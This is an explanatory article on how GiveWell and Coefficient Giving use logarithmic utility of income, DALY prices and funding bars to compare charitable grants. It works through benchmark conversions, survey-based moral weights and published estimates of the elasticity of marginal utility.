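# Logarithmic utility of income as a yardstick for comparing charitable causes

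## Choosing a curve and a unit for the value of income

Charitable funders who work on several causes have to compare different kinds of results, such as more spending money for a family in Malawi, a child surviving malaria, or lower rent in an American city. Two organisations have published detailed methods for doing this. GiveWell is an American charity evaluator that directs donations to health and poverty programs in poor countries. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises wealthy donors and makes grants in a wider range of fields, from scientific research to housing policy. Both assume that a person's welfare rises with the logarithm of their income, so doubling anyone's income for a year does the same amount of good, whatever they earn. They use this assumption to define a common unit, and they set the minimum return a grant must reach in that unit.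 The method covers help for people alive today. Open Philanthropy explained in 2021 that for farm animals and the far future, it spreads its money across different worldviews instead of attempting a single calculation.

In the simplest case, a funder can give a dollar either to an average American or to a Kenyan villager who lives on about a hundredth of the American's income. Measured in dollars, the two gains are equal. Most people would say the villager gains more, but to estimate how much more, the funder needs a curve that relates income to welfare.

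### The logarithm and its relatives

In economics, utility is a number that represents how well off a person is. Marginal utility is the utility gained from one more dollar. Strictly, utility in these models depends on consumption, the monetary value of the goods and services a person uses in a year. Very poor people save little, so their consumption is close to their income. GiveWell's models use consumption and Coefficient Giving's use income.

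Let c be consumption and let utility be u = ln(c), the natural logarithm. Marginal utility, the slope of this curve, is 1/c. An extra dollar adds 1/50,000, or 0.00002, to utility at $50,000 a year and 0.002 at $500 a year, so someone 100 times poorer gets 100 times as much from it. A given percentage gain adds the same utility at any starting level. A 1% gain adds ln(1.01c) − ln(c) = ln(1.01), or about 0.01, and doubling adds ln(2), or about 0.693. One log unit is a rise of 1 in the logarithm of one person's income for one year. By convention, 100 people who each gain 1% for a year also count as one log unit.

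The logarithm is one member of a family of curves:

u = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Marginal utility here is c^(−η), so η (eta) sets how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. At η = 0 the curve is a straight line, and an extra dollar does the same good at every income. At η = 1 the utility formula gives 0/0, but it approaches ln(c) as η approaches 1, because c^(1−η) is then very nearly 1 + (1−η)ln(c).

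If one person consumes 100 times as much as another, an extra dollar is worth 100^η times as much to the poorer person, where η is the exponent. That is 10 times as much at η = 0.5, 100 times at η = 1, and 10,000 times at η = 2. Doubling consumption is worth the same to everybody only at η = 1. At η = 2, a doubling is worth 100 times as much to the poorer person as to the richer one, and at η = 0 the reverse is true. Published estimates of η are not all 1, so using the logarithm needs justification.

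### Where the choice came from

The choice goes back to 2015, when GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were working together and needed a rule for deciding whether to make a grant or keep the money for later. According to Good Ventures' *Giving Now vs. Later*, a grant should look significantly better than giving the same sum to extremely poor people, because a funder could give away very large amounts that way at any time in the next couple of decades. The model for such giving was GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone. To compare grants that mainly benefit Americans with this standard, the partners took the value of money to be roughly proportional to the logarithm of income. They noted that mean American income was about 100 times what GiveDirectly's recipients consumed, and sought better than a "100x return" from such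 grants.

Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* gave a fuller explanation in 2019. GiveDirectly recipients lived on $0.79 a day, about $290 a year, while income per head in the United States was just over $34,000. Giving away $34,000 could therefore double one American's income for a year or, after about 10% for overhead, the incomes of about 106 recipients. If all doublings are equally valuable, giving the money to the recipients does roughly 100 times as much good.

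Open Philanthropy treated equal percentage gains in income as equally valuable at every income level because the logarithm is a common simplification and life satisfaction surveys make it a plausible starting point. It also acknowledged credible arguments for giving high incomes either more or less weight than the logarithm does. Coefficient Giving's current method page, *Cost-Effectiveness*, offers much the same defence. The logarithm simplifies the analysis because, unlike any other choice of η, it lets an analyst value a policy that raises incomes by 3% without knowing how rich the beneficiaries are.

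In the surveys, people rate their satisfaction with life, and researchers compare the ratings with respondents' incomes. Open Philanthropy cites 2008 papers by the economists Angus Deaton, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers that found a roughly linear relationship between wellbeing and the logarithm of income, so equal percentage increases in income go with roughly equal increases in reported wellbeing. *GiveDirectly happiness and log income*, a 2014 post, reports a slope of 0.35 standard deviations of wellbeing per log unit of income, or 0.24 per doubling.

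Stevenson and Wolfers returned to the question in 2013 and put several surveys on one scale. Open Philanthropy used their chart to work out that an average person at the global poverty line would need at least a 64-fold rise in income to double their life satisfaction. That is six doublings of income, so on a logarithmic curve each doubling adds at most about a sixth of the person's starting life satisfaction.

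The survey results are decent evidence for the shape of the curve over the incomes they cover, but they have two weaknesses. First, nobody knows whether a step from 3 to 4 on a satisfaction scale is the same gain in welfare as a step from 7 to 8. If the upper steps are larger, welfare rises faster than the logarithm at high incomes and the true η is below 1. Second, the surveys compare different people. A painful illness can leave someone both out of work and less content, and the slope then partly reflects the illness, which a gift of money would not cure.

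### Two units for one curve

Coefficient Giving measures value in Coefficient Giving dollars ($CG). One $CG is the welfare gained when someone earning $50,000 a year receives $1. The $50,000 figure was roughly US GDP per head when the funder adopted it. If 100 people who earn $50,000 each get a 1% raise, they receive $50,000 in total, which is worth $CG 50,000. Their raises add up to about one log unit of income. Since a 1% raise is worth the same to everyone, a log unit is worth $CG 50,000 at any income.

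GiveWell begins from the doubling. It assigns a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for one year, and a log unit is therefore worth 1/0.693 = 1.44, the figure in GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024). For income gains, converting between the two systems takes one multiplication:

| Change, lasting one year | Log units | GiveWell's units | $CG |
|---|---|---|---|
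| $1 more for a person on $50,000 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 | 1 |
| $1 more for a person on $500 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 100 |
| One person's consumption doubles | 0.693 | 1 | 34,657 |
| 1% more for each of 100 people | 1 | 1.44 | 50,000 |

The second row holds only for small sums. Suppose the person on $500 receives another $500. The first dollar is worth $CG 100, but the last is worth only about $CG 50, because the recipient's income is by then nearly $1,000. The whole gift adds ln(1,000/500) = 0.693 log units. Multiplying by 50,000 gives $CG 34,657, and dividing that by the $500 given gives a return of 69x. Applying the second row to the whole gift would have given 100x. Splitting the $500 between two people on $500 each raises the return to 81x.

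Real cash transfers are large enough that the value of an extra dollar falls noticeably as consumption rises. GiveWell estimates that a GiveDirectly transfer in Kenya adds $278 to each person's consumption in the first year, on a base of $652. That is a rise of 43%, or 0.36 log units. In Malawi the rise is 79%, or 0.58 log units. Multiplying the added dollars by 1/c, the value of an extra dollar at the starting consumption c, would overstate the first-year benefit by about a fifth in Kenya and by more than a third in Malawi.

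### GiveWell's benchmark

GiveWell reports its results as multiples of a benchmark, the value per dollar of raising very poor people's consumption with cash. It puts this value at about 0.003 units per dollar, or one doubling of consumption for roughly $330. GiveWell (2026) defines the benchmark using a person who consumes $2.15 a day in 2017 purchasing power parity dollars. These are adjusted for local prices, so one of them buys in Kenya what a dollar buys in the United States.

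Applying that definition directly gives too low a benchmark. At $2.15 a day the person consumes $785 a year, and 1/785 is 0.0013, less than half the stated value. The $785 is in purchasing-power dollars and must be converted to the actual dollars a donor spends, which buy more in a poor country. In GiveWell's Kenyan figures, a household transfer of $865 is worth $2,049 in purchasing power, which implies a conversion factor of 2.37. At that rate $785 costs about $331, and 1/331 is 0.003. The benchmark therefore depends on local prices as well as the poverty level. The Malawian figures imply a factor of about 2.9, which would lower the cost of the doubling to about $268 and raise the benchmark to 0.0037.

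In the other funder's unit, 0.003 doublings per dollar is 0.003 × 34,657, or about $CG 104. Counting only income, today's benchmark is therefore almost exactly the value the partners assigned to cash transfers in 2015. Health benefits and differences in modelling complicate the full conversion.

Until November 2025 the benchmark was GiveDirectly's main program, and "1x" meant as good as a donation to GiveDirectly. In *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024), GiveWell concluded that the program was three to four times as cost-effective as it had previously estimated. The largest part of the increase came from neighbours who receive no transfer but earn more when recipients spend theirs. Most of the rest came from fewer child deaths, poorer recipients and longer-lasting gains. If the benchmark had moved with the program, every other charity's multiple would have fallen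 by two thirds or more, even though none of them had changed what it did.

GiveWell kept its old estimate as a stopgap for a year and then, in GiveWell (2025), stopped using GiveDirectly's program to define its benchmark. The new benchmark counts only cash recipients' extra consumption, leaving out their health, their children's survival and any wider effect on the local economy. GiveWell acknowledges that it chose this method partly because it reproduces the old value and keeps past estimates comparable. GiveDirectly's program now scores three to four times the benchmark.

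The new definition uses a poverty line of $2.15 a day. According to Our World in Data (2025), the World Bank raised that line to $3 in June 2025, partly to reflect inflation between 2017 and 2021 prices and partly as a real increase. GiveWell kept the $2.15 line. Switching to $3 would have raised every program's multiple, because a benchmark person with more to live on gains less from each extra dollar.

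### How poor is the recipient?

Because marginal utility is 1/c, an error in c directly changes the estimated value of a dollar. If recipients are 70% richer than an analyst believes, a dollar does them 41% less good than the analyst estimates.

McGuire, Plant and Dupret (2022) accused GiveWell of an error of this size in *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers*. The three worked at the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to raise reported wellbeing. They pointed out that GiveWell had taken its baseline of $286 per person a year from a single early trial in Kenya. They collected figures from six studies of GiveDirectly's transfers and got an average of $485. On the higher baseline, the first-year gain from a $1,000 transfer shrinks from 0.35 log units to 0.22. They give this as a fall of 27%, and say they are confused that the program's overall cost-effectiveness falls by more, 38%.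 The 27% is a slip, because 0.22 is 37% below 0.35, which is in line with the fall in cost-effectiveness.

Their 70% is harder to accept. McGuire and colleagues describe the $286 as purchasing-power dollars, but a later publication from the same trial, which they cite in a footnote, puts household consumption at $157.60 a month in purchasing power. For a household of 4.7 people, that is about $402 per person per year. The $286 looks like actual dollars, in which case some of the difference between $286 and $485 comes only from comparing two currencies. GiveWell's later estimate for Kenya supports this, since $652 in purchasing power converts, at the factor of 2.37, to about $275. The logarithmic calculation works in either currency because it depends on the ratio of consumption after the grant to consumption before, but the result is meaningless if the two are in different dollars.

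When GiveWell revised its baselines in 2024, it moved in the opposite direction from what critics had urged. It had applied the Kenyan figure in every country, but now puts recipients' annual consumption at $652 in Kenya, $470 in Malawi and $450 in Mozambique, all in 2017 purchasing power. This change alone raised the estimate for the program in Malawi from 2.4 to 3.1 times the old benchmark, and in Kenya only from 2.1 to 2.2. GiveWell calls its model "very sensitive" to how poor the average recipient is, and says its sources are dated and do not always agree. For Rwanda, it considers baselines from $453 to $613 plausible, and the final estimate falls from 3.7 to 3.0 across that range.

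Averages can also make it hard to see who gains. GiveWell takes 10% off recipients' benefits because it expects richer households in a village to get more of them. These problems matter much less for programs whose effects researchers measure in percentages. GiveWell reads the main deworming trial as showing an income gain of 11.5%, which is 0.109 log units whether or not a child grows up poor.

### Consumption near zero

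As consumption approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit. A drop from $500 a year to $5 lowers utility by 4.6 log units, and a further drop to five cents lowers it by another 4.6. Under log utility, raising someone from one cent a year to two does as much good as raising someone from $50,000 to $100,000. Every curve in the family with η of 1 or more shares the defect of falling without limit near zero.

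Nobody survives a year on five cents, so no real grant involves such a person, but consumption values at or near zero still arise in survey data and in attempts to value a death. A household survey that misses the food a family grows for itself may record consumption close to zero, and a few such records can dominate a total. Using ln(c + x), where x is a small constant, reduces their influence and hardly changes the top of the curve, but someone has to choose x. Death is harder to handle. Treating it as a fall in consumption to zero fails because ln(0) is undefined, and if the analyst substitutes a small positive number, the size of the loss depends on the number chosen. The logarithm can compare incomes among people who have at least enough to live on, but the value of keeping someone alive has to come from another source.

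## Adding health effects and comparing a grant with the funding bar

Most of the grants that the two funders compare do not give people money directly. A malaria net, for example, may keep a child alive and raise that child's earnings years later. To value such a grant, an analyst estimates its effects on income and health, converts both to one unit, adds them, and divides the total by the cost in dollars. The analyst then compares the result with the bar, the lowest return at which the funder will normally make a grant. The analyst can use the logarithm to value the effects on income, but needs a separate way to value the effects on health.

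### Pricing a year of healthy life

Coefficient Giving measures health in DALYs (disability-adjusted life years). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. In Open Philanthropy's 2021 examples, saving someone who then lives another 10 years averts 10 DALYs, and sparing someone 10 years of an illness 20% as bad as death averts 2.

The years of life lost when a child dies are harder to count. By national life tables, a Kenyan child under five can expect to live about 68 more years. The Global Burden of Disease, a project that estimates the harm done by each major disease, assumes the same long life for everyone and counts at least 84 years lost. GiveWell's valuations at the time implied 51. Open Philanthropy adopted 51, mostly for consistency with GiveWell, and also noted that the children a program saves are probably poorer and less healthy than the average child.

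Until 2021 the funder valued a DALY at $CG 50,000, or one log unit of income, but nobody had documented why. Alexander Berger, who helped write the 2021 update, remembered that the figure appeared in older health economics and matched GiveWell's view that its life-saving charities were about 10 times as good as cash. A figure well above US GDP per head had also seemed wrong to him, because it implied that more value was at stake than all the resources in the economy. He later decided that this reasoning was mistaken.

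The new price is $CG 100,000, or two log units. The main evidence comes from studies of how people trade money against the risk of death, either in surveys or in their choice of jobs. Suppose a worker on $1,000 a year, with 40 years left to live, will accept an extra one-in-a-thousand risk of dying only if paid another $80. The risk shortens the worker's life by 0.04 years on average. The $80 is 8% of the worker's income, or about 0.08 log units, so this worker values a year of life at about two log units, or two years' income.

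Estimates of the value of a year of life vary widely. In rich countries, people tend to value it at 2.5 to 4 years of income. One study in rural Bangladesh implied 0.62 years of income, and one in China implied about 7. Extrapolating from rich countries to people at the global poverty line gives 0.5 to 4. Life satisfaction data suggested about 4, but this relies on strong assumptions.

Open Philanthropy could have defended a value of three log units on this evidence. It chose two partly to stay close to GiveWell's figure of 1.6 and to avoid a large change that it might later have to reverse. It also regarded a low value as cautious, since it already spent a larger share of its money on health than other philanthropists did, and it wanted a visibly round number. It uses two log units for poor countries and tests values from two to six for work that saves lives in rich ones.

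### Asking the people concerned

Few of the studies involved people as poor as those GiveWell's programs reach, so in 2019 GiveWell paid IDinsight, a research organisation that works in developing countries, to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents valued a year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income. They also valued young children's lives much more highly than adults', whereas GiveWell's staff had done the opposite.

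Before the survey, GiveWell combined the personal judgements of its staff. In early 2019 the combined values were 48 doublings for a child's life and 85 for an adult's. After the survey, GiveWell raised both to 100. In 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors how they compared deaths at different ages, and used their answers to adjust the value of 100 by age.

GiveWell (2025) lists the resulting moral weights, which are the values GiveWell assigns to outcomes relative to one another. Averting a newborn's death is worth 84 doublings, and averting a five-year-old's is worth 134. The weight then falls to 86 at age 40 and 12 after 80. Averting a year of life lost to disability is worth 2.3 doublings. Clubfoot in both feet has a severity of 0.237 on a scale where death is 1, so curing one case for 50 years is worth 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 27 doublings.

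To get the 2.3, GiveWell divided each of its values for deaths by the years of life remaining, then averaged the results over ages 10 and up. This equals 2.3 × 0.693, or 1.6, log units. Coefficient Giving's value of two log units is 25% higher.

GiveWell calls its approach unsatisfactory because it rests on "a number of ad hoc projects" without a clear rationale. The exchange rate between lives and consumption has large effects. GiveWell says that doubling the value it places on consumption might lift some income-raising programs above its funding bar.

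In 2025 IDinsight tried to get better answers from people in Kenya and India. Interviewers asked respondents to explain the questions back, gave them time to think and tested techniques that reward honest answers. None of this made preferences more consistent than in 2019. According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, about a quarter of the Kenyan respondents said that no number of extra cash recipients would persuade them to give up saving one more child. Respondents had shown similar resistance in the 2019 survey.

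Taken literally, a refusal implies that a life is worth infinitely more than cash, which makes any average that includes it infinite. An analyst can use the median, leave the refusals out or cap them, and each choice gives a different weight. The refusals suggest that many poor people would put more weight on saving lives than either funder does, but they could also mean that respondents rejected the question. IDinsight could not tell which, and recommends keeping the 2019 protocol for this trade-off.

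### Two worked estimates

Vitamin A supplements protect young children against infections. GiveWell estimated that $100,000 given to Helen Keller International's program in Kenya would avert 14 child deaths and add 500 log units of income. With rounded inputs, the value in $CG under Open Philanthropy's old and new weights is:

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| 14 child deaths | 14 × 68 × 50,000 = 47.6 million | 14 × 51 × 100,000 = 71.4 million |
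| 500 log units of income | 25 million | 25 million |
| Total | 72.6 million | 96.4 million |
| Return on $100,000 | 726x | 964x |

Open Philanthropy gives 747x and 977x, and rounding probably explains why these differ from the figures above. Although the value placed on a DALY doubled, the return rose by less than a third, because the value of the income gains did not change and the funder now counted fewer DALYs for each child's death. If a DALY were valued at four log units, near the top of the range in the studies, the same program would have returned about 1,680x. Valuing DALYs more highly would not have raised the return on a program that only increased incomes.

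The second grant, which Coefficient Giving uses to illustrate its method, paid for work on a cheap portable scanner that detects lead in paint. The scanner does good only if regulators validate its accuracy, countries with a serious lead paint problem use it, and regulators there then get lead out of the market. The funder estimated a probability for each step, multiplied its best guesses and concluded that the project would cut the worldwide harm from lead by 0.16% on average. That is about 23,000 years of healthy life, worth $CG 2.3 billion. The grant cost $350,000, so the return is about 6,500x.

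The scanner looks almost seven times as good as the vitamin A program, but its estimate is much less certain. Trials have measured the effect of vitamin A on child deaths, while the scanner's value depends on three guesses multiplied together. If each guess were 1.5 times the true value, the return would fall to about 1,950x. If each were double the true value, it would fall to about 820x.

### Why one bar for every cause

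Suppose the last dollar spent on clean air returns 3,000x and the last dollar spent on housing policy returns 1,000x. Moving $1 million from housing to clean air then adds $CG 2 billion of value. As the clean air program grows, it uses up its best opportunities and its return falls. As the housing program shrinks, it drops its weakest grants and its return rises. The funder can gain by moving money until the last dollar does as much good in one program as in the other. The same argument applies to spending in different years, after allowing for investment returns. This is why Coefficient Giving wants one bar for everything it measures in $CG.

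The argument for a common bar depends on estimates in different causes being equally trustworthy. If the housing team's figures are double the true values and the clean air team's are accurate, too much money will go to housing under a common bar. Open Philanthropy thought it should probably hold its own rough calculations to a somewhat higher bar than GiveWell's more careful ones, but it made no fixed adjustment.

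In practice, the bar has less influence on grants than the theory implies. In 2023, Open Philanthropy described GiveWell as close to an ideal funder that ranks all its possible grants and funds the best ones first until the money runs out. But Open Philanthropy's own program officers worked within annual budgets, and earlier commitments made up about 75% of the in-house spending it projected for 2024. Its bar mattered most when it was deciding whether to enter a new field.

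A single bar also requires a single unit. Income doublings can't measure the welfare of a caged hen, and the value of preventing a catastrophe depends largely on how much future generations count. For reasons like these, Open Philanthropy stopped formally applying its cash benchmark to all its giving some time before 2019. The bar now covers only money meant for people alive today, but it still depends on how large a share of the total that is. In 2023, when the funder planned to leave less for global health and more for reducing global catastrophic risks, the bar for health grants went up.

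### How the bars have moved

Coefficient Giving's bar began at 100x in 2015, the estimated return on cash transfers. It has changed several times since:

| Date | Bar | Cost of a healthy year at the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 100x | $500 |
| 2019 | 1,000x | $50 |
| 2021 | 1,000x, in new units | $100 |
| 2023 | About 2,100x | $48 |
| December 2025 | 2,000x | $50 |
| July 2026 | 1,000x | $100 |

The funding bar rose tenfold in 2019 because of the charities GiveWell had found. By the end of 2018, GiveWell rated seven charities at about 5 to 15 times cash, and they could use more money than donors were giving. A funder that could always give to them had no reason to make 100x grants elsewhere.

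In 2021 the funder kept its bar at 1,000x even though it now placed a higher value on health. Under the new value, the old bar would have been about 1,300x, so keeping it at 1,000x lowered the real standard by about 20% for GiveWell's usual mix of benefits. The funder accepted a lower standard mainly because its assets had grown and it expected other donors to give more.

By 2023 Coefficient Giving's assets had fallen by about a third from the end of 2021, which raised the bar. A shift towards catastrophic risks that year and strong new opportunities in fields such as air quality in South Asia also raised it. Assets then recovered, and Coefficient Giving lowered the bar slightly in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025).

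Seven months later, Coefficient Giving halved the funding bar. According to *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the main reason is that it expects much more money for this work in future, from Good Ventures and others. Future donors will take the best opportunities, so a dollar does more good now. Rapid progress in AI is a secondary reason. If transformative AI goes safely, it could make the world so much richer that there is less need for such giving later. Coefficient Giving warns that much of the expected money depends on very volatile assets and may never arrive.

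GiveWell's bar also depends on how much funding it expects. It once expected a bar of 6x its benchmark in 2025 if it raised $1 billion that year, but it used 10x when it expected less from Open Philanthropy. The bar was 8x in 2025 and 6x by May 2026. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) attributes the latest cut to higher funding projections and estimates that it could allow about $90 million of extra grants in the year. A program whose only benefit was saving children aged one to four, each worth 127 doublings, could spend about $5,300 per death averted at 8x and about $7,100 at 6x.

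A cut of this size is consistent with an older model. In 2021 Open Philanthropy assumed that doubling the money for GiveWell's recommendations would lower the return on the last dollar by 23%. GiveWell granted $418 million in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026. Under that model, an increase from $418 million to $1 billion would lower the return on the last dollar from 8x to about 5.8x.

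In November 2026 Coefficient Giving promised another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2027 and 2028. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) accepts that this will lower the return on GiveWell's last dollar. But the bar reflects only the return on the weakest grants. In 2025, when the bar was 8x, GiveWell estimated that its average return was 16x.

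### What a higher bar did to American causes

When Open Philanthropy raised its bar in 2019, it checked 33 of its largest grants for American policy and scientific research, worth $73 million. Staff had estimated the return on each grant before making it. All 33 estimates exceeded 100x, but only eight, for grants worth about $32 million, reached 1,000x. One grant, to the Target Malaria research project, made up more than half of that $32 million.

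The 100% pass rate at 100x is weak evidence that these causes beat cash, because Open Philanthropy was already using 100x as its bar when it chose the grants. It also thought the estimates were probably too high. Program officers made them for grants they already favoured, and many left out factors such as the chance that a key study would not replicate. If the estimates had been less optimistic, fewer than eight might have passed.

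Counting grants is a poor test of a funder that expects a few big successes to make up for many failures. The dollar-weighted average of the 33 estimates was slightly above 1,000x. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that a curve giving more weight to high incomes would make American work look better. Under the logarithm, such work has to raise incomes by about $1,000 per dollar spent to reach 1,000x if the beneficiaries earn $50,000. The funder became more doubtful about work that helps only people in rich countries, but it did not give up on policy and research. It hired staff to look for causes where advocacy or science could help the global poor.

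### Converting between the two bars

Coefficient Giving can apply its equal-returns rule to GiveWell's recommendations only if it can convert GiveWell's multiples into its own. In December 2025 it put 9x at GiveWell at roughly 2,000x. The calculation below is a reconstruction from the adjustments it described:

| Step | Running result |
|---|---|
| 9 × 0.0034 doublings per dollar | 0.0306 doublings |
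| × 0.693 × 50,000, to convert to $CG | 1,060x |
| × 1.19, for the 25% higher weight on health, which provides 77% of the benefits | 1,260x |
| × 1.6, for differences in modelling | 2,020x |

The 0.0034 is an assumption, and GiveWell's rounded figure of 0.003 would give about 1,790x. The other steps are better supported. Coefficient Giving previously used 1.18 for modelling and assumed that health provided 50% of the benefits. Replacing those values with the new ones raises the result by 44%, which matches the increase Coefficient Giving reports.

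The modelling factor comes from an exercise in which the two organisations estimated the value of each other's grants. In 2025, Coefficient Giving's estimates for GiveWell's grants were on average 1.11 times GiveWell's own. For Coefficient Giving's grants, its estimates were roughly three times GiveWell's. GiveWell is more sceptical that policy and research work will succeed. Coefficient Giving gave both sides' views equal weight and settled on 1.6, which it calls a "fudge factor".

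Coefficient Giving's July 2026 bar of 1,000x equals about 4.5x on GiveWell's scale, while GiveWell's own bar was 6x. On these figures, GiveWell was turning down grants that Coefficient Giving would have considered good enough. Closing that gap was the main reason Coefficient Giving gave for sending GiveWell so much of its extra spending. Without the 44% revision, 1,000x would equal about 6.5x, and Coefficient Giving's bar would be slightly stricter than GiveWell's.

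Neither organisation claims that its estimates are precise enough to establish a difference that small. GiveWell calls its figures "extremely rough" and relies on other factors, such as a charity's track record, when two estimates are close. In 2021 Open Philanthropy was not confident that its bar, or the estimates it compared with the bar, were within a factor of two of the true values.

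## Checking whether the curve has the right shape

Changing the curve can alter an estimate by far more than a factor of two. Under logarithmic utility, a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone on $500 a year as for someone on $50,000. That multiple is 10 at η = 0.5, about 330 at η = 1.26, 1,000 at η = 1.5 and about 1,500 at η = 1.59. Suppose a grant for American policy raises the incomes of people on $50,000 by $1,000 for every dollar spent. Under logarithmic utility, the grant does 10 times as much good as giving the money to the person on $500. The two are equally good at η = 1.5, while the grant does 100 times as much good at η = 0.5.

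Many people endorse curves much flatter than the logarithm, as Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2019 when it defended its American grants. But most published estimates of η imply a curve that bends more sharply than the logarithm.

### Published estimates of η

Some estimates use the same kind of life satisfaction data that the funders cite. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, used six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They treated people's answers as a measure of utility and estimated the η that best fit how the answers rose with income. The six estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26.

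Other methods infer η from what people and governments do. Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, applied four of these to British data and added the British life satisfaction result:

| Evidence | Main assumption | η |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | The government takes the same amount of utility from everyone | 1.52 |
| Saving | Households spread their spending over time to get the most from it | 1.58 |
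| Insurance | Households weigh the price of cover against their dislike of risk | 2.19 |
| Food purchases | The benefit of food does not depend on what else people buy | 3.57 |
| Life satisfaction | Everyone converts utility into a score in the same way | 1.32 |

The food estimate is too imprecise to be useful. Pooling the results gives 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61, which excludes 1, the value for logarithmic utility.

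That interval is narrower than the evidence justifies, because the tax estimate has about 85% of the weight. Under log utility, taking the same utility from everyone would mean taking the same percentage of everyone's income. British income tax takes a larger percentage from richer people, so the method gives an η above 1. But Parliament may have had aims other than taking the same utility from everyone, such as winning votes, and the small standard error doesn't account for that. Without this estimate, the pooled figure is 1.60, with an interval of 1.38 to 1.82.

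Some evidence suggests lower values of η. A commenter on a post by Nico, a researcher at the donor advisory charity Founders Pledge, cites *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, which infers η from how people's work responds to pay. Its average estimate is 0.71, but estimates vary greatly between data sources. The commenter also notes that in Stevenson and Wolfers's 2013 paper, life satisfaction generally rises more steeply with log income among rich people than among poor people, which suggests an η below 1. Experts also disagree. Groom and Maddison report that when Drupp and colleagues surveyed over 200 specialists in discounting, the mean answer was 1.3 and the median was 1. The economist James Hammitt (2026) argues that every method needs strong assumptions and that analysts have to choose weights by judgment.

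Much of this evidence comes from people far richer than those the funders help. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), a guide to weighting the effects of American policies by income, warns that academics know little about marginal utility at incomes below roughly $14,000 or above $140,000. Its weights fall from 5 to 0.2 over that range, which implies an η of about 1.4, and stay constant outside it. Under these weights, a dollar counts the same for someone on $500 as for someone on $14,000. The cap is meant to stop the poorest households from dominating every result, and the guide calls its level arbitrary. But a funder that compares $500 with $50,000 relies on a part of the curve for which there is little evidence.

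### Income growth and the discount rate

GiveWell itself uses more than one value of η. It discounts future income gains by 4% a year, and in 2023 it commissioned the research organisation Rethink Priorities to review that rate. Kudymowa and Hu explain in *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* that 1.4 percentage points of the 4% are for uncertainty about the future and 0.9 are for benefits that build on each other over time, such as better nutrition. The other 1.7 points account for recipients being richer in future.

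With any η, the value of doubling someone's consumption c is proportional to c^(1−η). If consumption grows at a rate g, the value of a doubling falls by about (η − 1) × g a year. GiveWell used an η of 1.59 and growth of 3%, which gives 1.77%. Its own figure is slightly lower, and Kudymowa and Hu found a small error in its calculation. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), the formula gives zero, so income growth is no reason to discount a doubling. GiveWell uses η = 1 to compare two people today and η = 1.59 to compare people today with richer people later.

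The origin of the 0.9 points is less clear. GiveWell's James Snowden told Rethink Priorities by email that this component was once 1.9 points and represented the returns people could earn on capital. Evidence that the effects of GiveDirectly's transfers fade over time weakened that argument, and Snowden wanted to cut the figure to zero. A colleague disagreed, so they halved it. Nico thinks this component also reflects the lower value of a doubling to richer people, which would make the total 2.6 points and the implied η 1.87. Nico is unsure about this and estimates that the effects of the inconsistency would be about a third smaller without this assumption.

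Nico's example is Unlimit Health, a charity that treats people for parasitic worms. It would spend part of a new donation in Madagascar, where GDP per head is about $500, and part in Côte d'Ivoire, where it is about $2,500. GiveWell's model gives doubling a person's income today the same value in both countries. It also assumes that incomes in Madagascar will quadruple in 48 years, and for that reason alone it values a doubling then at less than a third of one now. Nico concludes that within Madagascar, doubling an income of $2,500 counts for 30% as much as doubling one of $500, though the figure would be 25% with an η of exactly 1.87. Doubling an income of $2,500 in Côte d'Ivoire today counts in full.

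GiveWell could remove the inconsistency by using η = 1 throughout. On Nico's reading, the discount rate would fall to 1.4%, and Unlimit Health's deworming rating would rise from 12.1 to 23.2. Kudymowa and Hu would keep the 0.9 points, which gives a rate of 2.3%. An income gain that starts now and lasts 40 years is worth 54% more at a rate of 1.4% than at 4%, and 31% more at 2.3%. The estimated value of deworming rises by more than this because treated children don't start earning until years later.

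Using 1.87 everywhere would instead change how countries compare. Nico calculates that a doubling in Malawi would be worth 3.4 times as much as one in Kenya and 75 times as much as one in the United States. These ratios use GDP per head, which differs more between countries than the incomes of the people charities reach. With GiveWell's baselines for cash recipients, $470 in Malawi and $652 in Kenya, a doubling in Malawi is worth only 1.3 times as much as one in Kenya. For GiveWell, which mostly helps very poor people, changing the discount rate could matter more than weighting countries by income.

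Nico originally argued that the inconsistency leads funders to favour richer people. Suppose that doubling an average income counts the same in every country, but that η is above 1 within each country. If the average income is $500 in Madagascar and $50,000 in the United States, doubling either is worth the same. Doubling an income of $1,000 in Madagascar is worth less than doubling one of $500 there, so it is also worth less than doubling one of $50,000 in the United States. Karthik, who works at GiveWell but was giving personal views, replied that the same rules also make doubling $500 in Madagascar worth more than doubling $100,000 in the United States. The rules contradict each other, but they do not systematically favour the rich. Nico accepted this and edited the post to say that they "can" do so.

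Karthik also suggested a more charitable interpretation, that the discount is a practical correction for the logarithm, which is convenient but overstates gains at higher incomes. This is a reasonable defence within one program. But when programs are compared, deworming is marked down because its recipients will be richer one day, while a program for people who are already that rich is not.

The British government has the opposite inconsistency. Its discount rate is 3.5%, of which 1.5 points are for impatience and catastrophic risk, according to its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*. The other 2 points come from an η of 1 and growth of 2%. But its 2018 guidance on weighting gains to rich and poor people uses Layard, Mayraz and Nickell's higher estimate of η.

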